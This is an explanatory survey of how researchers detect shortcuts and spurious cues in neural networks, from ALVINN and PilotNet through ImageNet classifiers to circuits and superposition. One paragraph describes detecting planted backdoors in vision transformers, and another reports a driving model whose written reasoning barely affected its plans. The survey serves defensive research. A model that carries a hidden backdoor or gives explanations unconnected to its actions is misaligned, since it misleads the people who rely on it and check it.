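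The method also needs properties that vary smoothly. Road position and orientation are obvious choices for driving, but Pomerleau expected the choice to be harder in other tasks, such as recognising letters. For those tasks, he suggested starting with cluster analysis, which groups inputs that produce similar hidden activations. If the letters b, d and h fell into one group and g, p and q into another, the network might be using the height of each letter's centre of mass. A researcher could then vary that height, using distorted letters or meaningless shapes, and see whether any hidden unit's activation changed with it. The example was hypothetical, but the idea is useful for finding proxies because researchers can use the network's activations to choose which property to test, instead of guessing it in advance.

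### A planted pattern in the corner

Pomerleau found the grass proxy by accident. Yang and colleagues, whose map of MNIST weights came up earlier, added a proxy to different numbers of training images so they could compare the resulting networks.

The networks in this experiment had two hidden layers of 256 units each, so each pixel had 256 weights to the first hidden layer. The map displayed only the largest. A dark pixel means that at least one hidden unit is sensitive to it, but the map doesn't show how that unit affects later layers, which is the information Lehky and Sejnowski found they needed.

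The top left corner of the map was blank at first and darkened as the share of altered images in the training set rose to one in 30. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trend and don't identify how many altered images it takes for the corner to become noticeable.

The corner is probably one of the easiest places to see such a change. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the corner pixels are normally zero. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input pixel's value, so weights from a pixel that is always zero stay at their small random starting values. Any pattern in the corner therefore stands out against an almost blank background. A pattern on top of the digit would be much harder to spot, because the network needs large weights there anyway.

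Yang and colleagues also ran three behavioural tests:

- **Accuracy on ordinary test images** gave no warning. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the MNIST networks, whatever the pattern and however many images contained it.
- **The spurious score** is the share of test images on which adding the pattern raises the network's probability for the planted digit by more than 0.1. It was this score that rose after only a few training images with random noise.
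- **Accuracy on images with the pattern added** was somewhat lower even for networks that had never seen the pattern in training, and it began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered images.

The last two tests produce numbers, which the researchers averaged over several networks, while someone has to judge the map by eye. But both tests can only be run by someone who already has the pattern, and the map doesn't require it. In principle, a person who had never heard of the pattern could look at the map and ask why the corner was dark. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice the dark corner without being told, so the experiment doesn't show how often the map would lead someone to discover a pattern. They also drew the map only for a small corner pattern. Networks generally learned the random-noise patterns more easily, but those cover the whole image, so they wouldn't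 show up in one obvious place on a map.

A noise pattern was hard to remove once a network had learned it. Yang and colleagues removed the altered images and trained the networks for another 70 passes through the remaining data, but the spurious score stayed about the same. On MNIST, part of the reason may be that the border pixels were zero again, so nothing in the data changed their weights. Weight decay, which shrinks weights whether or not their pixels are active, and adding Gaussian noise to the images both reduced the score when the researchers used them from the start. Noise had made ALVINN rely more on grass, but grass was present and useful in every training image, whereas the MNIST patterns were rare.

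Yang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in ordinary photographs. They removed every training photograph with a particular setting, such as autumn, and put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. They counted how often the network mistook other things photographed in autumn for that object. In five of nine trials, ten photographs were enough to affect the network's answers significantly, though they were less than 0.02% of the training set.

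A map like the one for MNIST would not have revealed this, because signs of autumn can appear anywhere in a photograph. The network was also convolutional. It applied the same small grids of weights at every position in the image, so its first layer can't be drawn as a map of which parts of the image matter.

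## How were later driving networks checked for unintended cues?

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a convolutional network that engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained to do ALVINN's job with far more data and computing power. NVIDIA later named it PilotNet. The network has nine layers: one that rescales the image by a fixed formula, five convolutional layers, and three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every value from the layer before, as ALVINN's units did. It outputs a single steering command. The training images came from about 72 hours of human driving, and the engineers added shifted and rotated views, much as Pomerleau had. On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads.

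### Weights with no fixed place in the image

Pomerleau drew ALVINN's weights as a picture of the road, but nobody can do this with PilotNet's early weights because the network applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, all over the image. Yang and colleagues' photograph network does the same. Each kernel in PilotNet's first convolutional layer has 5 by 5 weights for each of the image's three colour planes, or 75 in all. It moves across the image two pixels at a time and calculates a value at each stop. These values form a feature map with the same layout as the image.

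PilotNet has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 trained weights, so each weight serves about 100 connections on average. A picture of a kernel might show that it responds to an edge between dark and light, but the kernel responds to that edge both in the middle of the lane and at the roadside. If PilotNet steered by roadside grass, as ALVINN had, the weights in its first layers would not show which part of the image it relied on.

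Each weight in the first fully connected layer is again tied to a position, because it applies to a value at one place in the last feature maps. But that value depends on a wide patch of pixels and on five layers of kernels, so the weight has no obvious meaning even though its location is known.

The engineers therefore looked at activations. The feature maps in the first two layers showed the outline of the road when the network was given an image of an unpaved road, and mostly noise when it was given an image of a forest. This is fair evidence that PilotNet encoded the road's edges, but not that it used them to steer.

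### PilotNet's map of influential pixels

A year later, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, combined the activations from all five convolutional layers into one map for each camera image:

1. Average the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the map from the top layer to the size of the map below it.
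3. Multiply the two maps, place by place.
4. Enlarge the result and multiply it by the next map down, and so on until it reaches the size of the camera image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Because the layers' values are multiplied together, a spot scores highly only if it is active in every layer. Ignoring the enlargement, a spot with a value of 0.9 in all five layers would score about 0.59, and one with 0.5 in all five would score about 0.03.

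In one example, the map highlighted lane lines and the bottoms of cars but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. On a road without lane lines, it highlighted parked cars, and in a third image, the grass at the edge of the road. The researchers judged these to be sensible cues that a human driver would also use.

The calculation leaves out the three fully connected layers, which turn the features into a steering command. If all the weights in those layers were zero, PilotNet would give the same command for every image, but its maps would not change. So the maps alone can't show what the network uses.

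Bojarski and colleagues tested the maps by shifting parts of the image sideways and recording the steering command. They selected the places where the map exceeded a threshold and widened each selected region by 30 pixels. Shifting only these regions changed the steering command in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

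The test is good evidence that the highlighted regions together control the steering, but it can't separate the effects of the lane lines and the grass because they moved together. To find out whether PilotNet depended on grass, someone would have to move or remove the grass alone.

Each map also describes only one image. It can show that PilotNet responds to grass beside the road in that image, but not how PilotNet would steer on a bridge with no grass. A weight diagram covers every input at once, and PilotNet's engineers gave up that coverage when they used maps instead. Maps of thousands of images would still cover only situations that someone had photographed. Grass may be the best cue available at the edge of an unmarked road, and a map doesn't show whether the network could steer without it.

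### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

Some proxies are easier to find by training two networks on different inputs and comparing how they perform. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. On the road, it would brake only when the light was already on. A network trained on images without the dashboard would have to learn to brake for pedestrians.

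De Haan and colleagues used the car only as an illustration and ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks to copy an expert's actions, and gave some networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen.

All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out examples, and in Pong, those with the extra input predicted them better. But when the networks played for themselves, those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. An expert often repeats an action, so copying the last one is a good way to predict the next. Once the network is in control, the last action is its own, and it can keep repeating a mistake. Pomerleau had blocked a similar shortcut in ALVINN's brightness unit.

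The paper cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained one network with a record of the car's past positions and another without it.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

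The collision counts varied widely between runs, but as in the Atari results, the network that did better on recorded driving drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues also developed a way to identify the misleading input. They gave every input variable an on/off switch and trained one network to act under random switch settings. Then they ran it under various settings and used linear regression to estimate which switches raised the score. In Pong, another network first compressed each frame into 30 numbers. This gave over a billion possible switch settings, but the regression needed only one coefficient per switch. The method kept the numbers that described the ball and paddles and switched off those that described the printed digit.

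The method works best when each variable describes one thing. When the researchers mixed the variables of one control task, the score fell from −137 to −145 with one version of the method and from −140 to −165 with another. Hidden units often mix features similarly, so switching them off one at a time could have the same problem.

### Planning a route from the car's own speed

By 2023, many driving networks output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering command. A common test used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, and measured the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. This test is open-loop, meaning the car never follows the network's plan.

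In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner with no cameras or other sensors facing the road. Its input was 21 numbers: 12 for the car's recent positions and headings, six for its velocity and acceleration, and three for a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate (0.14% compared with 0.19%), a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819. The command also contained information about the driver's future path, because the researchers derived it from where the driver went in the next three seconds.

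This shows that a planner can do well on the test without seeing the road, but not that VAD ignored its cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined VAD itself by altering its inputs in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* "Ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning.

| Change to VAD's input | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
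| Blank camera images | 0.46 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 |
| Speed set to 100 metres per second | 208 |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, yet its plans were only 9 centimetres worse on average. When the speed it was given was 50% too high or too low, the error was about 3.2 metres, and it was nearly twice that when the speed was off by 100%. A planner that mostly extends the car's current motion would produce roughly these results.

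A planner can reasonably be sensitive to speed, because a slower car covers less ground. The cameras' small effect is more worrying. Without them, the share of plans that hit another object rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.5% to 3.7%. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and extending the current motion is usually right there, so training does little to make a planner learn more than that.

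### Shortcuts in the driving models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since studied this shortcut in newer models by changing inputs, recording activations or redesigning the network. In the studies below, no one looked for it in the weights. Doing so might be worth trying because speed is a named input, so researchers could trace the weights leading out of it, though large weights alone would prove little.

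In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blame network design for planners' reliance on ego status. Many planners mix ego status into the image features early, which makes it easy to rely on. The paper's alternative has one branch that plans from the scene and another that plans mainly from the car's motion, then combines the two.

Newer tests can have the same weakness as nuScenes. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a planner's camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same place, which could show the road layout but not the current traffic. After further training on these memories, the planner scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, against 93.7 with cameras. NAVSIM covers only four seconds, and the car's initial motion often reveals that the driver has already begun to brake. On Bench2Drive, where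 the car starts from rest and must handle traffic over longer routes, replacing the images lowered the score from 61.0 to 34.7. The NAVSIM result mainly shows a weakness in the benchmark, since the planner with cameras may still have used the images.

The evidence is more direct for Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) made pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A probe on the model's visual activations told the scenes apart almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998 where 0.5 is guessing. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, so the model encoded the obstacle but made too little use of that information when planning. In recorded driving, removing the car's motion history changed the planned travel distance about ten times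 as much as blanking the cameras did.

Its written reasoning had even less influence. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning that called for emergency braking led to nearly the same path as reasoning that called for hard acceleration. Reading the model's explanations would therefore be a poor way to find out which cues determine its path.

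Two other groups used sparse autoencoders to examine planners. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of features, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each feature will have a clear meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) combined 9,000 images with different routes and motion histories. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, compared with 24.0% for motion history and 26.1% for the intended route. Combinations involving the image explained another 18.5%. These shares depend partly on how different the chosen histories were, and they measure what the planner encodes. To test whether the planner uses the features, the researchers compared how features responded to edits, such as an added stop sign, with how the planner behaved when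 those features were amplified. The effect on braking went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, modestly better than chance.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, came closer to finding a proxy that nobody had named in advance. One planner they studied rates each possible path separately for collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. They found that a feature for a car close ahead affected the traffic-light rating, probably because cars often queue at lights. In another planner, removing the rear camera's images left the features unchanged, so that planner apparently did not use the camera.

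They also switched off three features that seemed harmful in the first planner, and its overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner kept to the road better but made less progress. The feature that linked a car ahead to traffic lights was not one of the three, and the traffic-light score was already 0.999 out of 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether that link ever causes bad driving.

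## Can the last layer of an image classifier reveal a shortcut?

PilotNet's early weights have no fixed place in the image, and its later weights act on features with no names. An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "hummingbird" or "freight car", has the same problems in most of its layers, but its last layer is easier to read. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of hidden features, often about two thousand numbers, and the last layer adds them up to get a score for each class:

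score of class *k* = *b*(*k*) + *w*(*k*, 1) × *h*(1) + *w*(*k*, 2) × *h*(2) + …

Here *h*(*j*) is the activation of feature *j*, *w*(*k*, *j*) is the weight from that feature to class *k*, and *b*(*k*) is a constant. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Each score is the constant plus one contribution from each feature, equal to the feature's activation times its weight. No later layer can cancel or reverse these contributions. Pomerleau did the same multiplication for ALVINN's hidden units.

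Here is an example for the class "hummingbird", with invented numbers and a constant of zero:

| Hidden feature | Weight | Activation, bird at feeder | Contribution | Activation, feeder alone | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and wings | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Red feeder | 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 2.00 |
| Tree trunk | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| Score | | | 3.50 | | 1.79 |

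The feeder has less than half the weight of the beak and wings, but it adds more to the score because its activation is larger. If no other class scores above 1.79 on the picture of the feeder alone, the classifier will label it a hummingbird. Using contributions instead of weights also avoids the scale problem from the grass sensor example.

The weights have to be compared across classes, because only differences between scores affect the classifier's answer. If the feeder feature had a weight of 0.4 for every class, it would not affect the answer. Someone also has to work out that the second feature responds to feeders, since the weights alone don't show this.

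### Ranking features by contribution

In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used contributions to look for proxies in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. They examined the last layer of a "robust" network, which had been trained on images slightly altered to mislead it. Hidden features in such networks tend to correspond to things people can recognise. This network had 2,048 hidden features before its last layer.

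For each class, Singla and Feizi averaged each feature's activation over the training images that the network assigned to that class. They multiplied each average by the feature's weight to the class and kept the five features with the highest results.

An earlier method instead selected the features that best predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi avoided this because a network can classify every image correctly by using a proxy. The proxy then has little connection with mistakes, so the earlier method would miss it, and a held-out test misses proxies for much the same reason.

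Paid online workers then judged what each feature responded to. They saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to activate the feature more strongly. The altered versions helped when a heat map was ambiguous, as when one covered both a cougar and some wires and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires. Five workers decided whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as "core" if most chose the main object and "spurious" if most chose one of the other two.

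The study covered five features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 in total. Workers judged 160 of them spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five were spurious. More of the spurious features ranked fourth or fifth than first to third, which suggests that checking more features per class would have revealed more spurious ones.

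To test whether classifiers used these cues, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of a class that most activated a feature and added random noise to the region in the heat map. An ordinary network was 95.4% accurate on the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise on a spurious region such as the water lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This count is generous because a class qualifies even if only its most damaging spurious region and least damaging core region differ by that much. On average, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

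Singla and Feizi used the robust network's weights to choose which cues to examine, then tested those cues by changing the images and measuring how much accuracy dropped in ordinary networks. The drops are fair evidence that ordinary networks use the cues, but they don't show that inspecting those networks' own weights would have revealed them. The method also can't find cues that a heat map can't show, and Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples.

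### Cues that appear in only some of the images

Ranking features by their average contribution to a class's score can miss a cue that appears in a minority of the class's images. Suppose a feeder adds 2 to the hummingbird score in 15% of the training images and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.3, so it ranks below a feature that adds about 1 to every image's score, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ranking by variance reverses the order, because the feeder's contribution has a variance of 0.51 and the other feature's has a variance of 0.09.

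Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, based their method on this variation. They also used a robust network with 2,048 features, and their method divides a class score as follows:

1. For each training image of the class, list the contributions of all 2,048 features to the class score.
2. Subtract the average list for the class, which leaves each image's deviation from a typical image.
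3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these deviations vary most. Each direction, or component, is a fixed mixture of features.
4. For any image, calculate how far its deviation extends along each direction and multiply by the sum of the direction's entries. The result is what that component adds to the score.

An example with two features shows why the last step works. Suppose an image's contributions exceed the class average by 3 and 4, so its score exceeds the average by 7. If the first direction is (0.6, 0.8), the deviation along it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction's entries sum to 1.4, so this component adds 5 × 1.4 = 7 to the score. The second direction is at right angles to the first and adds nothing, because the deviation lies entirely along the first. With 2,048 features, the parts from all the components still add up exactly to the score, apart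 from a constant.

The constant can also hide a cue that contributes the same amount in every training image, because a cue that doesn't vary can't appear in any component. Ranking by average contribution would find such a cue easily.

Neuhaus and colleagues examined the 128 components with the most variance in each class. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to maximize the component's contribution to the class score. They kept the ten components whose images produced the highest confidence in the class. Confidence depends on the scores of all the classes, so this step accounts for rival classes, unlike the ranking in Salient ImageNet.

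A researcher then marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images that activated the component most all contained that same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained in 233 classes.

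One of them was the hummingbird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to Singla and Feizi's robust network, the five top-ranked features for hummingbirds responded to similar images and missed the feeder. Using components instead of single features therefore seems to matter, at least for cues like this one. They also report that an extended Salient ImageNet has more spurious features (630 in 357 classes), but the two counts aren't comparable because they come from different networks and Singla and Feizi's criterion was looser.

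### Testing a cue without its object

Neuhaus and colleagues wanted to find cues that could produce the wrong answer by themselves. They ranked nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by how much a spurious component added to the class score, then looked for highly ranked ones that contained the cue but not the object.

They found many photographs that their robust network and three ordinary ones all misclassified in the same way. The networks labeled graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas, and bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. ImageNet's test set probably wouldn't reveal most of these errors, because it contains few if any pictures like graffiti without a train.

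The search also showed that the feeder component responded to more than feeders. Many of the photographs from the search were of red flowers, which parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate, so Neuhaus and colleagues had to search another website for feeders. A name chosen by looking at five images can be too narrow.

The benchmark made from these photographs has 75 images for each of 100 classes. A network's score is the probability that it rates the class as more likely for a real image of the class than for an image with only the cue, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The robust network scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, an ordinary network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Some cues, such as feeders, are classes of their own in that version. Every image in the benchmark had already misled at least two of the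 four networks, so the scores measure performance on hard cases, not how often networks fail in normal use.

The decomposition also allows a simple repair, which removes any amount a spurious component adds to the class score and leaves the rest of the score alone. This raised the robust network's result from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The improvement is good evidence that these components were partly responsible for the errors. The gains were much smaller in ordinary networks, where Neuhaus and colleagues had to find matching directions. ConvNeXt-L, for example, went from 0.803 to 0.819. Either the matches were imperfect or much of the cue's effect reached the score by other routes.

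### Work since 2025

Researchers from both groups have since turned to models that take questions about images and answer in words, and their newer methods test behaviour instead of inspecting weights. The last layer of such a model has weights for the word "yes", but the model uses the same ones for questions about any object, so there is no separate set of weights for "hummingbird" to inspect.

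Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) note in *SpurLens* that the older approach found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. They ask a language model which things often appear alongside an object, use a detector to rank photographs by how clearly they show each thing, and compare the answers of the model being tested on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, recognised everyday objects in 96.9% of photographs with the most influential cue and in 86.4% of those without it.

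*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) starts from a model's errors. It generates images that cause the model to detect an object that isn't there, then searches billions of web images for similar ones. Across three models, it found over 19,000 clusters of such images. In one cluster, pictures of beads caused a model to detect a leopard, an error few people would have thought to test for.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the features entering the last layer of a small classifier. One of the autoencoder's features responded to towers in photographs of both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Flovik then edited the last layer directly, multiplying each weight by a number between 0 and 1. The more a weight's input belonged to the tower feature, the smaller the number.

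Accuracy on petrol pumps fell, while accuracy on churches hardly changed, probably because the network could also use stained glass and steeples. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, so the tower feature had apparently been counting against that class. The same feature can therefore be essential for recognising one class, reasonable evidence for another and a hindrance to a third. This experiment used only a few classes. In a test with 100 classes, Flovik found that more classes shared features and that there were more side effects.

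### Comparing the weights for two tasks

In all the studies of last-layer features so far, a person had to work out what a feature meant. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* avoids this by comparing the last-layer weights for the intended task with the weights for a suspected cue. As the first section described, the researchers tested a network that identified body parts in fetal ultrasound images and found that it encoded the scanner model but mostly did not seem to use it. The method has four steps:

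1. Train the network to distinguish the fetal head, abdomen, femur and thorax, then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Train a separate last layer to identify the scanner from the same 2,048 hidden features. Do the same for other information about the image, such as the hospital or the mother's age.
3. Find the main directions in which the hidden features vary across the training images. Keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance, and at least 50. Project every set of weights onto these directions.
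4. Compare each body part's weights with each scanner's weights by cosine similarity.

For projected weights *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

It is 1 if the weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The projection removes the parts of the weights that don't affect how scores vary between images. Suppose the weights on two features are (3, 4) for "femur" and (3, −4) for a certain scanner. Their cosine similarity is (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28. But if the second feature has the same value in every image, its weights only add a constant to each score. Projection removes them and leaves 3 and 3, which have a similarity of 1. The projection mattered less in the real network, where keeping all the directions lowered the similarities slightly. Keeping as few as ten directions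 made the similarities vary between training runs.

### How much similarity to expect by chance

A similarity of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the weights for unrelated tasks are. The researchers therefore trained a separate network for each task and compared the last-layer weights across tasks. The similarities formed a narrow distribution around zero, which served as the null distribution. Similarities between the weights for different classes of the same task were slightly negative on average, because those classes compete for the same images.

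This reference is of limited use because feature 212 in one network has no particular reason to match feature 212 in another. Weights from separate networks would have a similarity near zero even if both tasks used the same cue. A comparison within one network is more informative, and the researchers made one by changing the training images.

In the full dataset, training a network on all the tasks at once raised its accuracy at identifying the scanner from 77% to 97%. Although this network encoded the scanner more strongly, the similarities between its weights for body parts and its weights for scanners stayed low.

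The researchers then made two smaller datasets. The balanced one had 300 images for every combination of body part and scanner. The biased one had these numbers:

| Body part | Voluson S | V830 | E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 150 | 150 | 658 |
| Head | 150 | 700 | 150 |
| Femur | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Thorax | 700 | 150 | 150 |

The similarities stayed within the null distribution when the images were balanced but rose when they were biased, and the rise was much larger in the network trained on all the tasks together. Accuracy at identifying body parts was 99.0% with balanced images and 98.3% with biased ones, so accuracy did not reveal the change.

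### Which task relies on the other's cue?

The paper presents this rise as proof that the method detects shortcuts, but acknowledges that similarity doesn't show the direction of influence. That limitation is a serious problem in the biased dataset. Someone who knew only the scanner could name the right body part for at most 52% of the images (2,058 of 3,958), so a network with 98% accuracy must get most of its information from something other than the scanner. But knowing only the body part would be enough to name the right scanner for 70% of the images, compared with about a third by guessing among the three scanners.

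The body part was thus more useful for predicting the scanner than the scanner was for predicting the body part. The similarity may have risen because the scanner weights used anatomy, not because the body-part weights used the scanner. One check would be to train the network on biased images but the last layer for the scanner task on balanced ones, where anatomy doesn't predict the scanner. A more direct test would be to run the network on images that break the link between body part and scanner.

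Low similarity isn't conclusive either, because the projection ignores how much the data vary along each direction it keeps. Suppose two independent features have variances of 100 and 1, and the weights are (1, 1) for the femur and (1, −1) for a scanner. The similarity between the weights is zero, but the first feature dominates both scores, so their correlation across images is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. It's unclear whether anything like this happened in the ultrasound network, but similarity between weights alone can't rule it out. The scanner result therefore supports only the conclusion that scanner information was "apparently not used."

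The researchers also applied the method to SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its prediction aligned moderately with cervical length, which doctors use to assess the risk, and only weakly with the scanner. It also aligned moderately with pixel spacing, the physical size each pixel represents. Pixel spacing is a machine setting, but the designers would hardly call it a proxy, because they deliberately gave it to the network so that it could judge size.

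The researchers rightly dismissed the strongest similarity they discuss, which was with the baby's birth weight. A similarity between two sets of weights is only meaningful if both sets can predict what they were trained to predict. The last layer trained to predict birth weight scored only 61, where 50 is guessing, so its weights hardly represented birth weight.

Every comparison also needs labels for a cue that someone already suspects. Neuhaus and colleagues could find the feeder without looking for it because the component method doesn't need such labels.

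### Shortcuts that form in earlier layers

All of these methods take the last layer's input features as given. Suppose an earlier layer combines two cues, so that the "beak and wings" feature in the first example also activates when there is a feeder. The last layer would then show a large contribution from beak and wings, as the designers intended, but the proxy would be hidden inside that feature. Heat maps might reveal the mixture, but only if someone looked at an image where the feeder activated the feature.

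In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much of a shortcut lies in each part of a network. They used three image tasks with a misleading cue: a digit printed in the corner, the background behind a bird, and a person's gender in a task about hair colour. In the versions described here, the cue matched the right answer in almost every training image. They trained pairs of networks together, with some layers shared. One part learned from clean images and the other from images with the misleading cue. Then they counted errors on clean test images.

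When only the last layer was trained on the misleading images, using features learned from clean ones, it produced at most 0.6% of the extra errors in the digit and background tasks and up to 17.5% in the hair-colour task. So the last layer rarely creates a shortcut by itself, and the earlier layers must first turn the cue into a prominent feature.

In the reverse arrangement, the earlier layers learned from misleading images and only the last layer learned from clean ones. This removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors, depending on the task and the type of network. Most of the extra errors therefore depended on how the last layer weighted its features, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect those weights. The remaining 12% to 33% came from the features themselves, and inspecting the last layer's weights would not reveal them.

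*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a network's first few layers with its last layer to look for signs of a planted backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network choose one particular class. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that continues to the last layer, so an early layer can affect a class score fairly directly. The researchers measured how closely each class's last-layer weights aligned with the weights of the first few layers, and looked for a class that stood out. This often identified the right class when the pattern was a slight warping of the image, but less often when it was faint noise tailored to each image.

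## Can the connections between hidden features be read from the weights?

A researcher can't find a proxy from the last layer's weights if an earlier layer has already mixed it into an intended feature. To find where they were mixed, the researcher has to interpret the weights between hidden features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that this is possible, at least for small parts of a network. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, and looked for circuits, which are groups of features together with the weights that connect them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes the approach as two "not at all easy steps": understand what the units respond to, then understand the weights between them.

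One unit in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights from features in earlier layers favour wheels at the bottom of the region it covers and windows at the top. Anyone who knows which earlier features detect wheels and windows can work out from these weights what the unit does. If one of the largest weights had come from a feature for asphalt, it would have revealed a possible proxy.

Researchers can test this kind of interpretation by changing a circuit's weights, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect. Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand for a family of curve-detecting units, following their own account of how the circuit worked, and the hand-set circuit behaved much like the original. They also found many smaller weights whose role they could not explain.

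The layer after the car detector is harder to interpret because the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, and a reader can't tell which ones matter.

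### Three features in two dimensions

The spread-out car feature is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in tiny networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. A network stored extra features when each one was rarely active, but when features were often active, it kept only as many features as it had numbers and dropped the rest.

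Suppose a network has to store three equally important features, A, B and C, in two units. The best arrangement gives each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. To recover a feature, the network measures how far the combined activation extends along that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so when A alone is active at strength 1, the network gets 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Replacing negative values with zero removes the errors, but this works only when one feature is active at a time:

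| Active features | Values for A, B and C | After replacing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If three features are each independently active in 1% of inputs, two or more are active together in about 1% of the inputs where any is active. If each is active in half of inputs, that share rises to 57%. Superposition therefore causes far less interference among rare features than among common ones.

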